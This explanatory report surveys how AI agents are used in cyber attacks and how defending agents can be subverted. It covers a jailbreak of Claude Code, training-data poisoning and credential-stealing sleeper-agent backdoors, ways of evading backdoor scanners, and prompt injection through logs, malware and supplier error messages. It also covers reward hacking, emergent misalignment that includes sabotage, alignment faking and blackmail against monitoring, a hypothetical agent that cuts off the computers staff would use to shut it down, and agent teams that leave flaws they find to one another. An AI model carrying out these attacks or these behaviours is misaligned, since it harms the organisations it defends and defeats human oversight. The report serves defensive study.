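These cases came to light in different ways. Anthropic could observe the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. The agent Symantec described sent its instructions to a decoy, and the operator of exploit_agent left a server exposed. Google says today's attack agents "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

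A careful attacker running a quiet agent on private hardware would probably appear in none of these reports. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, called the May case "the tip of the iceberg" and suggested that other zero-days developed with AI probably exist, according to The Signal's *Google* (2026). He may well be right, but nobody can use the known cases to estimate how many remain hidden, because the known cases are the ones in which the attacker was careless or unlucky.

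Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and credit an AI with work that a person or an ordinary program did. The Italian team warns that each of an agent's actions can look like normal traffic on its own. Defenders have to look at the timing, origin and order of many actions to recognise an agent. Captured instructions or a server full of agent software are much better evidence of an agent than an attack that seemed too fast for a human.

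The reports can therefore show that something has happened at least once, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Four of the five Swiss attacks succeeded, but this does not mean that agents succeed 80% of the time, because the victims came forward voluntarily. A company that repelled an agent may never have noticed it or seen any reason to call the government.

Another reason for caution is that the companies reporting these attacks often sell protection against them. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), the announcement that accompanied its November findings, declares that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promotes a product called Google AI Threat Defense. The technical report also includes an invitation to book a demonstration, placed before the first finding. Anthropic's disclosure was awkward for the company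 because its own product had done the spying, but it also advertised how capable that product was.

A commercial motive does not make the findings false. Companies that run large computing services can see attacks that nobody else can, and the government agencies, which have no product to sell, broadly agree with Google about what is happening. The motive is a better reason to distrust slogans and claims that an attack is a "first" than to distrust a description of a particular server.

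### Is AI only making old attacks faster?

CSIS took a sceptical view in spring 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. CSIS accepted that this was possible in a laboratory, but argued that real attackers were using AI to make existing methods faster, cheaper and easier to use. The security firm CrowdStrike had counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but most relied on familiar tactics.

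CSIS called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". It treated the espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed as an exception and the Mexican break-ins, which a person directed throughout, as more typical. It also warned that AI-written code often contained errors, which unskilled criminals could not recognise. On this view, AI mainly helped moderately skilled groups, which could check a model's work but had too few people to operate on a large scale.

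The argument's claim about methods has held up well. Symantec found no new techniques in its agent. Hultquist said in November that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and at much greater scale. Britain's agency traced the attacks it had seen to old weaknesses, such as missing login checks and badly configured systems.

Later evidence also supports the warning about errors. After the developers of PHP, a web programming language, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. But a system that tests its own exploits against many websites can still succeed with a high failure rate, and it does not need a skilled person to pick out the ones that work.

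The claim about autonomy soon looked wrong. Within about seven months of the Mythos announcement, Google had found exploit_agent and the Italian team had watched agents break into many systems without human input. CSIS had also advised policymakers that an autonomous agent using a zero-day against critical infrastructure was not the threat that mattered. The Swiss cases only partly support that advice. Attackers with agents did breach infrastructure operators, but there is no sign that they needed a zero-day.

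Speed and cost can matter a lot even when the method is old. Researchers using language models produced working exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day of learning about them. Schütz now wants organisations to install critical patches within 24 hours, according to *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026). He also points out that an agent "cannot get into a system" unless the system has a flaw. That is reassuring for an organisation that can patch its software overnight, but a small firm or a hospital may need weeks. Such a delay was less risky when attackers had to do more of the work by hand.

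Lower costs may also change who becomes a victim. Small and medium-sized companies were among those hit in Switzerland. A skilled criminal might once have thought such companies not worth the time, but an agent can attack many at once for little extra money. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, expects governments to keep their advantage in long, sophisticated operations while smaller criminal groups save on work that used to require a specialist.

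### Why refusals do not settle the matter

AI developers train their models to refuse to help with crime. Refusals stop some people and slow down others. In the Mexican case, Claude Code at first refused to survey the agencies' systems, but the attacker overcame the refusal and was using Claude Code in a live operation 40 minutes later.

Misuse is hard to prevent partly because attackers and defenders ask models for the same work. Only the authorised scope separates a security test from a crime, and a model that sees only the text of a request often cannot check that scope. Attackers can therefore lie about who they are and what the work is for. In November 2025 Google reported that some attackers had posed as students or researchers, and the instructions Symantec captured presented the theft of login details as legitimate software development. A model that refused every ambiguous request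 would be harder to misuse, but it would also block defenders trying to fix the flaws that attackers exploit.

A company that runs a model for its customers can also watch for suspicious patterns across many requests and close the accounts responsible. Anthropic detected and disrupted the espionage campaign even though its model had complied with the attackers' requests. Such monitoring works less well when criminals steal access to someone else's account or AI service, because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. That customer also gets the bill. According to Matthews, some victims have faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day.

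An attacker who runs an open-weight model may not need a provider, in which case no company can watch the requests or close the account. The attacker can also alter the model, including the safety behaviour its developer trained into it. However, the attacker has to supply the hardware and may have to settle for a less capable model. Exploit_agent used both commercial and local models, so a commercial provider that refused its requests or cut off its access might have weakened the system without stopping it.

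## How can an enemy turn a defender's own agent against it?

An attacker can sometimes use an agent that the target is already running. A defending agent holds credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open the systems it guards. It acts in seconds, often before anyone has looked at what it is doing. Staff also expect it to do unusual things, such as reading thousands of files or disconnecting a computer at three in the morning. They may assume it has found an intruder when it does something they would probably question from an ordinary employee's account.

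An enemy can interfere with the training of the agent's model, tamper with software the operator gets from a supplier, manipulate the agent while it is working, or take control of the agent itself. These methods require different kinds of access, and the evidence that anyone has used them outside a laboratory is stronger for some than for others.

### Poisoned training data

Developers take much of a language model's training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An enemy can therefore plant material in the training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not want, which is called data poisoning. The enemy usually wants to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as an unusual phrase or a date. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

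Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Large models therefore seemed fairly safe, since even 0.1% of their training text is a huge amount to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

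It took more than 100 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and very little on their share of the text. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training that shapes how an already trained model behaves. The backdoor in that case made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

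Poisoning therefore looks much easier than people had thought, but an enemy who wants to hijack a cyber agent needs a backdoor that does more than make a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues left open whether the same few documents could teach an agent to take harmful actions. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

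The enemy needs very little access for this route because it only has to publish text where developers will collect it. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. But the enemy has little control, because it cannot know whether a developer will filter the text out or whether the intended victim will ever use the resulting model. A developer might notice the same strange phrase recurring across unrelated documents, but an operator will probably see nothing until the trigger appears.

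An enemy has a more direct way to corrupt agents that keep learning after deployment, because it can stage the events they learn from. Kott raised this concern about battlefield agents in 2018. But data poisoning has been shown mostly in laboratories, and there seems to be no well-documented case of an enemy using it to take over a working cyber agent.

### A backdoor from a supplier

A model's supplier controls all of its training data, so it can add malicious examples directly. Anyone can adapt an open-weight model and publish the result, and many users choose among such models by their test scores.

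Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An attacker can hide malware in the files that accompany a model, so that it runs when someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners are the first line of defence against this. An attacker can also train a backdoor into the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that determine its behaviour. Malware scanners can't detect this kind of backdoor, because the weights contain no malicious code.

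Criminals have reportedly used the first method. *The Thing Protecting You Is Now the Target*, a reposted newsletter, describes a package that posed as an OpenAI model and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It had 244,000 downloads in 18 hours before the platform removed it. The account is second-hand, and the number of downloads does not measure how many people ran the malware.

Backdoors in a model's weights are known mainly from experiments. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave harmfully when they saw a trigger, such as a particular year. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, so the paper is not evidence that any enemy has made one. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a more specialised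 form of training later improved removal, even when the defender did not know the trigger.

The models in *Sleeper Agents* produced harmful text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to agents that act. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an agent did software work and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the date was before 2026 and the agent did only what the user had asked. In the poisoned version, the date was 2026 and the agent also issued a command that sent the user's credentials to an outsider. The agent's reply to the user was identical in both.

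After fine-tuning on these conversations, two small open-weight models issued the extra command in at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and in at most 0.6% of the others. In the main test, they never mentioned the command in their replies. The original models mentioned it more than 90% of the time when shown the same command and its result, so the training caused the omission. The larger model's average score on 18 standard tests barely changed. An operator who chose that model for its scores and read its reports would have had no reason to suspect it.

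The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. Across 161 training runs, no model learned a backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the models often misbehaved even without the trigger, which made them easier to detect.

### Can a defender find the backdoor?

The agent's commands are the most promising place to look. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small, fast program picks out dangerous-looking commands, and a language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justified them. The recommended version caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent that issues 10,000 legitimate commands a day would trigger about 170 false alarms. The malicious commands in the test were all copies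 of one command, so the test did not measure how well the monitor would catch a different theft.

An operator that has the weights can also make the model's output more random and watch for stray malicious commands. A large platform that distributes models could train a clean model the same way and compare it with the suspect one. But standard safety tests did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones.

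Other researchers try to find the trigger itself. Microsoft built a scanner around three weaknesses of backdoored models: they tend to concentrate on the trigger and nearly ignore the rest of the request, they may repeat fragments of the data used to poison them, and they often react to an incomplete or misspelt trigger. In tests on backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. With only 13 clean models, however, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one in four chance of raising no false alarms.

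The scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, which is a bigger limitation for cyber defence. An agent with a backdoor might act differently on every network, and Microsoft found varied outputs harder to trace back to a trigger. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it cannot check a commercial model that the operator can only access over the internet.

A defender may find clues to a backdoor's trigger without finding the trigger itself. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases close to the trigger of a rebuilt sleeper agent, but none of them activated the backdoor. An investigator could follow up on such phrases, but they would not prove much alone.

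The enemy can also read research on detecting backdoors and use it to evade detection. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two kinds of small model, using the weights alone. When the attacker changed the training to hide from this method, it recovered no part of the trigger in any of 16 cases, and the backdoor worked as well as before. A scanner's detection rate against attackers who don't know about it is therefore a poor guide to its performance against an intelligence service that does.

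### Prompt injection

An enemy can mislead an agent through the material it reads, without altering the underlying model. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, and the agent treats them as orders. This works because language models cannot reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from outside material. Messages from other agents carry the same risk, and an agent may adopt goals from them.

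An enemy needs only to place instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. This is called prompt injection, and Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes it as the first stage of a longer attack. In one demonstration, researchers delivered the injection to an AI assistant through a calendar invitation. If an agent can write and run code, a successful injection may give the attacker control of the computer the agent runs on.

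Security work exposes an agent to a lot of hostile text. In July 2026 Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research group, demonstrated an attack they called Friendly Fire on Claude Code and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agents were reviewing outside software for security problems, a common defensive job. Instructions planted in that software led them to run malicious code on the user's own computer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. The attack worked with four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*, it required the agents to be running in a mode that lets them approve their own commands. That mode also makes agents useful at night, when nobody is there to approve commands.

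Even a legitimate supplier can send instructions to a customer's agent. In early December 2026 Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company that rents out computing services, acknowledged doing so. A developer had found that the service was using error messages to ask his agent for details of his computer and of the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools. Alibaba called this a measure against automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). There is no sign that any agent complied. The developer's checks indicated that the messages came from Alibaba, so an agent that trusted everything from a verified supplier would have had no protection.

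### The intruder's log entry

Suppose an agent guards a water company's network. Its operator has told it to keep intruders out, isolate any computer they reach and write a summary for the morning shift. One night an intruder probes the company's public website. The website logs each request, as it should, including any text the sender put in it. In a request, the intruder poses as the company's security team and writes that the activity is an approved test.

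The agent reads the log and mistakes the enemy's message in it for guidance from its own side. It then marks the probing as a test and leaves the affected computer connected. The morning summary lists no incidents overnight.

If the operator now checks the agent's instructions, they will be unchanged. The agent may even give a sincere-sounding account of how it protected the company. In terms of the NATO group's cycle, the intruder has changed the agent's estimate of the network but not its goals. Similarly, a guard told to admit only staff will let in a burglar who wears a convincing staff badge, and rereading the guard's orders will not reveal the mistake.

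A different message could make the agent cause damage itself, instead of just failing to notice the intruder. If the agent accepted a claim that the intruder had taken over the computer controlling the pumps, it might disconnect that computer to protect it. The agent would still be pursuing its stated goal while producing the result the enemy chose.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested the principle behind this invented example in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. They gave artificial logs to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to classify entries, summarise them or recommend a response. For each of these three tasks, they tried four styles of planted message against four levels of defence, with 120 malicious entries in each of the 48 combinations. They assumed the attacker had no password or access to the internal network, and knew only that an AI would read the logs at some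 point.

Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious entry classified as harmless. False claims of authority, like the one in the example, succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no defence. Telling the model that the log contained untrusted data cut this to 15%. Summaries were more vulnerable. Without a defence, text that imitated the structure of trusted material spoiled 96% of them, mostly by making the model leave out the attack or play it down. It rarely made the model call the attack harmless, so a supervisor who searched only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all these failures. Comparing a sample of summaries with the original logs would be a better check.

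Planted messages succeeded in 26.6% of cases on average without a defence, and in 11.8% with the defence that performed best on average. These averages understate the risk because they include styles of message that almost never worked, and an intruder would choose one that did. Against that same defence, the most effective style still spoiled 38% of summaries.

The model was old and could only give advice, and the logs were artificial. Newer models may resist the same messages better, although the Friendly Fire results show that capable models from 2026 were still vulnerable to injection. The damage could also be greater when an agent can act on its conclusions without a person reading them first.

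### What attackers have tried

Attackers now use prompt injection against defensive AI in real malware. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples that Cisco Talos, a security research group, had collected between January 2025 and July 2026. All contained text meant to influence an AI that analysed them. One of these messages appeared word for word in nine other malicious scripts by at least four attackers, so the idea is spreading by copying. In tests, the best techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time.

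Groups linked to states are also trying prompt injection against defenders' AI tools. In June 2026, *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm SentinelLabs had found the technique in malware connected to North Korea. In September, the security company ESET described an attack on a target in Ukraine by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. The group had added text designed to trigger an AI scanner's safety refusals, so that the scanner would stop reading before it reached the malicious part. ESET's account, WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, gives good evidence that the group expected to meet an AI, but does not report that the trick worked.

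Most of these attackers wanted to blind an AI that inspects files, which is less ambitious than giving orders to an agent that controls a network. *Your AI Coding Assistant Is Now the Weapon*, an unsigned blog post, describes a more ambitious attack in February 2026 that affected about 4,000 machines, in which an AI coding tool followed planted instructions and handed over the credentials for publishing software updates. That tool was not a defending agent, and an unsigned post is weak evidence for the details, but it would be unwise to assume that agents obey planted instructions only in demonstrations.

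Fetterman points out that the planted text has to be readable, so defenders can always look for it. This should help with malware, where a sentence addressed to an AI is obviously out of place. It helps less with emails and logs, which are full of ordinary sentences that people can reword endlessly. Collecting more examples of attacks may not solve the problem either. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

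### A stolen or altered agent

An enemy that has already broken into a network can attack the agent directly. Besides its model, an agent has written instructions, stored memories, tools, credentials and a channel for its operator's orders. Altering any of these may be enough to redirect it.

Turning a defender's agent against it usually requires a lot of access, such as control of the computer the agent runs on or of the account that manages it. An enemy with that much access could do serious harm without the agent, but taking over the agent is still useful because its credentials may open systems the intruder has not reached, and because its actions arouse less suspicion. Giving each agent fewer permissions would limit the additional systems an intruder could reach through it.

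An agent's memory may be easier to reach than its other parts. An agent that keeps notes between tasks can store planted text and act on it days later, after the original message is gone. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days, each in a different way, including one through poisoned memory.

An enemy could also copy an agent, leave the original running, and practise against the copy until it learned what the agent overlooks. If the agent uses an open-weight model, the enemy can download the model legally and has to steal only the rest of the agent. The agent's instructions alone would be useful, because they reveal its limits and the tools it may use. Alibaba's error messages contained requests for this kind of information, whatever the company meant to do with it.

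A defender may detect an altered agent by comparing its files and settings with a trusted copy, or by noticing commands that don't fit its tasks. An invalid signature is another possible sign, as in the Blue-17 scenario. A copied agent is harder to detect because its behaviour does not change. The only signs might be an unfamiliar login or a large data transfer.

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an enemy altering a working defence agent. Perhaps it has rarely happened, since few organisations gave such agents much power until recently. Victims may also have mistaken an attack for something else. If a hijacked agent cuts a hospital off from its network, people will probably assume at first that the agent made a mistake.

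## How can harmful behaviour arise when nobody asks for it?

An agent can cut off a hospital without an enemy's help. Suppose a defending agent disconnects a ward's computers one night, and investigators find no intruder, no planted message and no harmful order. At least four explanations remain:

- A reward that left something out. The agent's training penalised missed intruders but took no account of interrupted treatment.
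- Reward hacking. The agent's score rose with every computer it isolated, so it isolated computers that posed no threat.
- Carry-over. The agent picked up a bad habit in an unrelated part of its training, and the habit surfaced on the hospital's network.
- A subgoal. Staff were about to use one of those computers to switch the agent off, and disconnecting it let the agent carry on with its task.

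Yampolskiy's taxonomy would probably class most of these causes as mistakes, but they need different fixes. For example, correcting the reward should fix an omission in it, but may not remove a habit the agent learned elsewhere.

### A reward that leaves out the patients

In reinforcement learning, developers have to express what they want as a score. Suppose a defending agent loses 1 point if a compromised machine stays connected to the network, and 0.1 points for disconnecting any machine. The agent cannot be sure which machines an intruder has reached, so it estimates a probability for each. Its expected loss from leaving a machine connected equals that probability, while disconnecting the machine always loses 0.1 points. The agent therefore loses fewer points on average by disconnecting any machine whose chance of compromise exceeds 10%.

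Now suppose that one machine runs intensive care, and that the true cost of disconnecting it is 5.

| Chance of compromise | Expected loss if it stays connected | Loss from disconnecting, according to the reward | True loss from disconnecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.1 | 5 |

When the probability that an intruder has reached the machine is 30%, the agent disconnects it to save an expected 0.2 points, and the hospital suffers a loss of 5. Even if an intruder had certainly reached the machine, leaving it connected would mean a loss of only 1, so on these figures disconnecting it is never justified. The agent caused this harm without malfunctioning. It estimated the risk correctly and chose the best action according to its reward, but the reward did not count harm to patients. A more accurate detector would not help, because the agent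 would disconnect the machine with even greater confidence.

In general, the agent should disconnect a machine when the chance of compromise exceeds the harm from disconnecting it divided by the harm from leaving it connected while compromised. If an intruder could tamper with the treatment itself, the harm from leaving the machine connected might be 20, and the threshold would be 5 divided by 20, or 25%. These harms can also change from hour to hour, since an intensive-care machine with no patient attached is much like any other computer.

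Investigators can fairly easily confirm an omission from the reward if they can see it, because they can work out which action it favoured in the situation the agent faced. If the agent took that action, and its operator still objects after learning all the facts, the reward is probably at fault. Correcting the reward and retraining the agent should then remove the behaviour.

One remedy is to write a more detailed reward, with a separate penalty for everything that matters. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, by Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) of the Alan Turing Institute, found that this can backfire. The researchers trained defending agents in two simulators, including Yawning Titan, where the networks had 2 to 50 machines. Some agents got the usual detailed reward, which subtracts points for each compromised machine and for certain actions. Others earned a point whenever no machine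 on the network was compromised. The researchers trained 25 agents for each set-up and counted the machines an attacker had compromised. They included machines that the agent recovered within the same turn, which the usual scoring misses.

Agents with the detailed reward had 6.2 compromised machines on average, compared with 2.7 for those with the simple reward and 2.0 for those that also lost a point when the entire network was compromised. Agents that only lost a point for total defeat did worst, with 10.3, even though their reward was also simple. This was partly because total defeat becomes rarer as an agent improves, which leaves it with less to learn from.

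The other simulator imitates a company network with 13 machines. There the advantage nearly vanished, with 1.3 machines compromised under the simple reward and 1.4 under the standard one. The agents with the simple reward were better at stopping the attacker from gaining high-level privileges on important machines. But they let the attacker disrupt the most important server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward, and their worst 5% of episodes were worse. A likely reason is that the simple reward withholds the same point whether the attacker takes over an office computer or disrupts that server.

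In Bates and Hicks's simulations, attackers and the defender also took turns, and each episode began with a clean or nearly clean network, so the results may not hold on a real network. Neither kind of reward accounted for effects on patients, and an agent that earns points only for a clean network gets none for keeping intensive care running.

Developers can also ask a language model to set the rewards. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), researchers asked one to make a simulated defender more proactive. It produced a new table of rewards, and they compared how the resulting agents performed against ordinary, stealthy and aggressive attackers. This saves work, but the word "proactive" does not specify how heavily to penalise an interruption. The language model has to fill in that penalty and could easily omit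 it.

### Reward hacking

The agent in the intensive-care example did the job its reward described, but in reward hacking, an agent raises its score without doing the job. Suppose a company scores its agent by how few security alerts are still open in the morning. The agent could investigate the alerts, but it could get the same score much faster by closing them all unread.

If an agent happens to find a shortcut that works, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to take the shortcut again. Harder tasks may make this more likely, because attempts to do the task as intended often fail and receive no reward.

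Loopholes are common even when developers look for them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that its developers had audited beforehand. They still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during training, as increasingly capable agents tried to maximise their reward. Some tasks had leaked their own answers, but others were broken because they had no problem statement, so not every fix was a response to a hack.

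There is also evidence that reinforcement learning itself encourages reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had gone through further reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often. One pair of models is not conclusive, but their similarity makes many other explanations less likely. A model may also learn to hack before reinforcement learning, from example solutions produced by another model that cheated. *Countdown-Code* (2026) recommends keeping only examples that actually solve the task, because a passing score does not guarantee that they do.

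The clearest evidence of reward hacking comes from tasks that nobody can solve honestly. The benchmark ImpossibleBench changes the tests for a programming problem so that they contradict the instructions. A program that follows the instructions must fail these tests, so a pass means that the model cheated. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used such tasks to test whether training a model to have a good character would keep it from learning to hack. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, this character training and then trained it on coding tasks with loopholes, and it still learned to hack.

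A company can do something similar by reopening a random sample of the alerts its agent has closed. One wrongly closed alert is weak evidence that the agent is exploiting a flaw in the check, because a poor check can also miss an ordinary mistake. The evidence is stronger if the agent keeps using the same shortcut and its score falls when someone fixes the flaw.

Reward hacking can cause harm well outside the task where it began, and it contributed to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It can also change how a model behaves when there is no score to earn.

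### Bad habits that carry over

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training language models on a narrow kind of misconduct made them misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code, which the users had not asked for and were not warned about. When the researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, some of the answers praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, though the training examples contained nothing of the kind. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

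Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was also absent in models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Since the insecure code was identical whether or not the user had asked for it, its flaws alone could not explain the change. Betley's team suspected that the difference lay in what the behaviour implied. An assistant is being helpful when it gives flawed code to a teacher who asked for it, but seems malicious when it slips that code to an unsuspecting user.

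The best-known figure, that fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, comes from eight questions that the researchers had picked after seeing interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it rose to 65% when the questions resembled the coding examples used in training. All three figures describe the same kind of model, so a single percentage is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

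A November 2025 Anthropic study examined the problem in a setting closer to ordinary AI development. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about some possible reward hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training that had those loopholes. Once the model had learned to hack, it also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be better aligned than it was, although nobody had trained it to do any of this.

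Dubiński and colleagues report that after further safety training on ordinary conversations, the model's misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. An operator who judged a cyber agent by its conversation would therefore miss most of what was wrong.

The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable on these tasks. The model still hacked, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. This fits the comparison with the teachers, because permission changes what an act implies about whoever does it.

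### Do the results hold up?

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment on an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests and loopholes, five times for each set-up. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so in almost every attempt. They also became more misaligned in other tests, including one where a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor it. Models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed did not change in this way. As in Anthropic's experiment, giving the models permission to hack prevented this wider misalignment, although the researchers note that a replication on other models had found no measurable benefit.

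They then tried giving the permission before the reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. After it learned to hack, however, it was more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated views about its own conduct may therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change the model.

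Other replications show that carry-over is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o, using 240 new prompts. They then tested 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters, and only two showed the effect consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell in all four models it tested after insecure-code training. The two open-weight models among them were also very large, so this result fits the pattern. Training on reward hacking gives mixed results too. GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, for example, learned to cheat at a wide range of coding tasks but showed almost no misalignment elsewhere.

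Schreiber and Goldstein regard the effect as an avoidable result of training for too long. The models they studied had, on average, mastered 93% of the insecure-code task before wider misalignment appeared, so a developer could often stop in time. Stopping early is useful if the developer already suspects the data, but to find the right moment, Schreiber and Goldstein had to compare each model with a matching one trained on secure code. A developer who does not know that some training tasks reward cheating has no such model for comparison and no obvious reason to stop early.

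Researchers also disagree about what the models learn. A popular explanation is that training on narrow misconduct gives a model an "evil persona" that affects its answers in every setting. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that harmful behaviour spreads more predictably. Before any harmful training, they measured the distance between 822 prompts and the training examples in the model's internal representations. After training, the model tended to give more harmful answers to the prompts that had been closer to the training examples. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was -0.73, where -1 would mean that distance predicted the ranking perfectly. They found this in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, using data that included bad medical and financial advice, so Schreiber and Goldstein's size threshold does not seem to apply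 to every kind of harmful data.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar dependence on context. After training on a mix of insecure code and ordinary, helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The rate rose to 25% when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code. They also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. Those models behaved well unless a question mentioned fishing or the sea, much like models with a backdoor, although no attacker had planted one.

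To show that a bad habit has carried over, a developer would therefore need a comparison model that had the same training without the misconduct, tests in settings unlike the training, and tests in settings that share some of its features. None of these studies used an agent that guards a network. But if misconduct spreads most easily to similar situations, a model that learned to cheat at computer tasks is a worrying choice for an agent that does only computer tasks.

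### Good habits that do not carry over to a team

The opposite problem can arise in teams of agents. A model that behaves responsibly alone may behave less responsibly in a team, even when every member runs on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. It focused particularly on diffusion of responsibility, a social psychology term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it.

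In the main experiment, agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, while a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how far to favour lives over money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would have brought the average cost to $1,445.

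In one version, a single agent did the whole job, and in another, a manager divided it among eight programmers. The team's programs caught fewer of the patients with sepsis than the single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 for the other two models.

Judging from the transcripts, teams seem to have done worse because their members were less likely to test the finished program as a whole and to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent. Across all five models, the share of the patients caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents' programs than for teams'. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and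 tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

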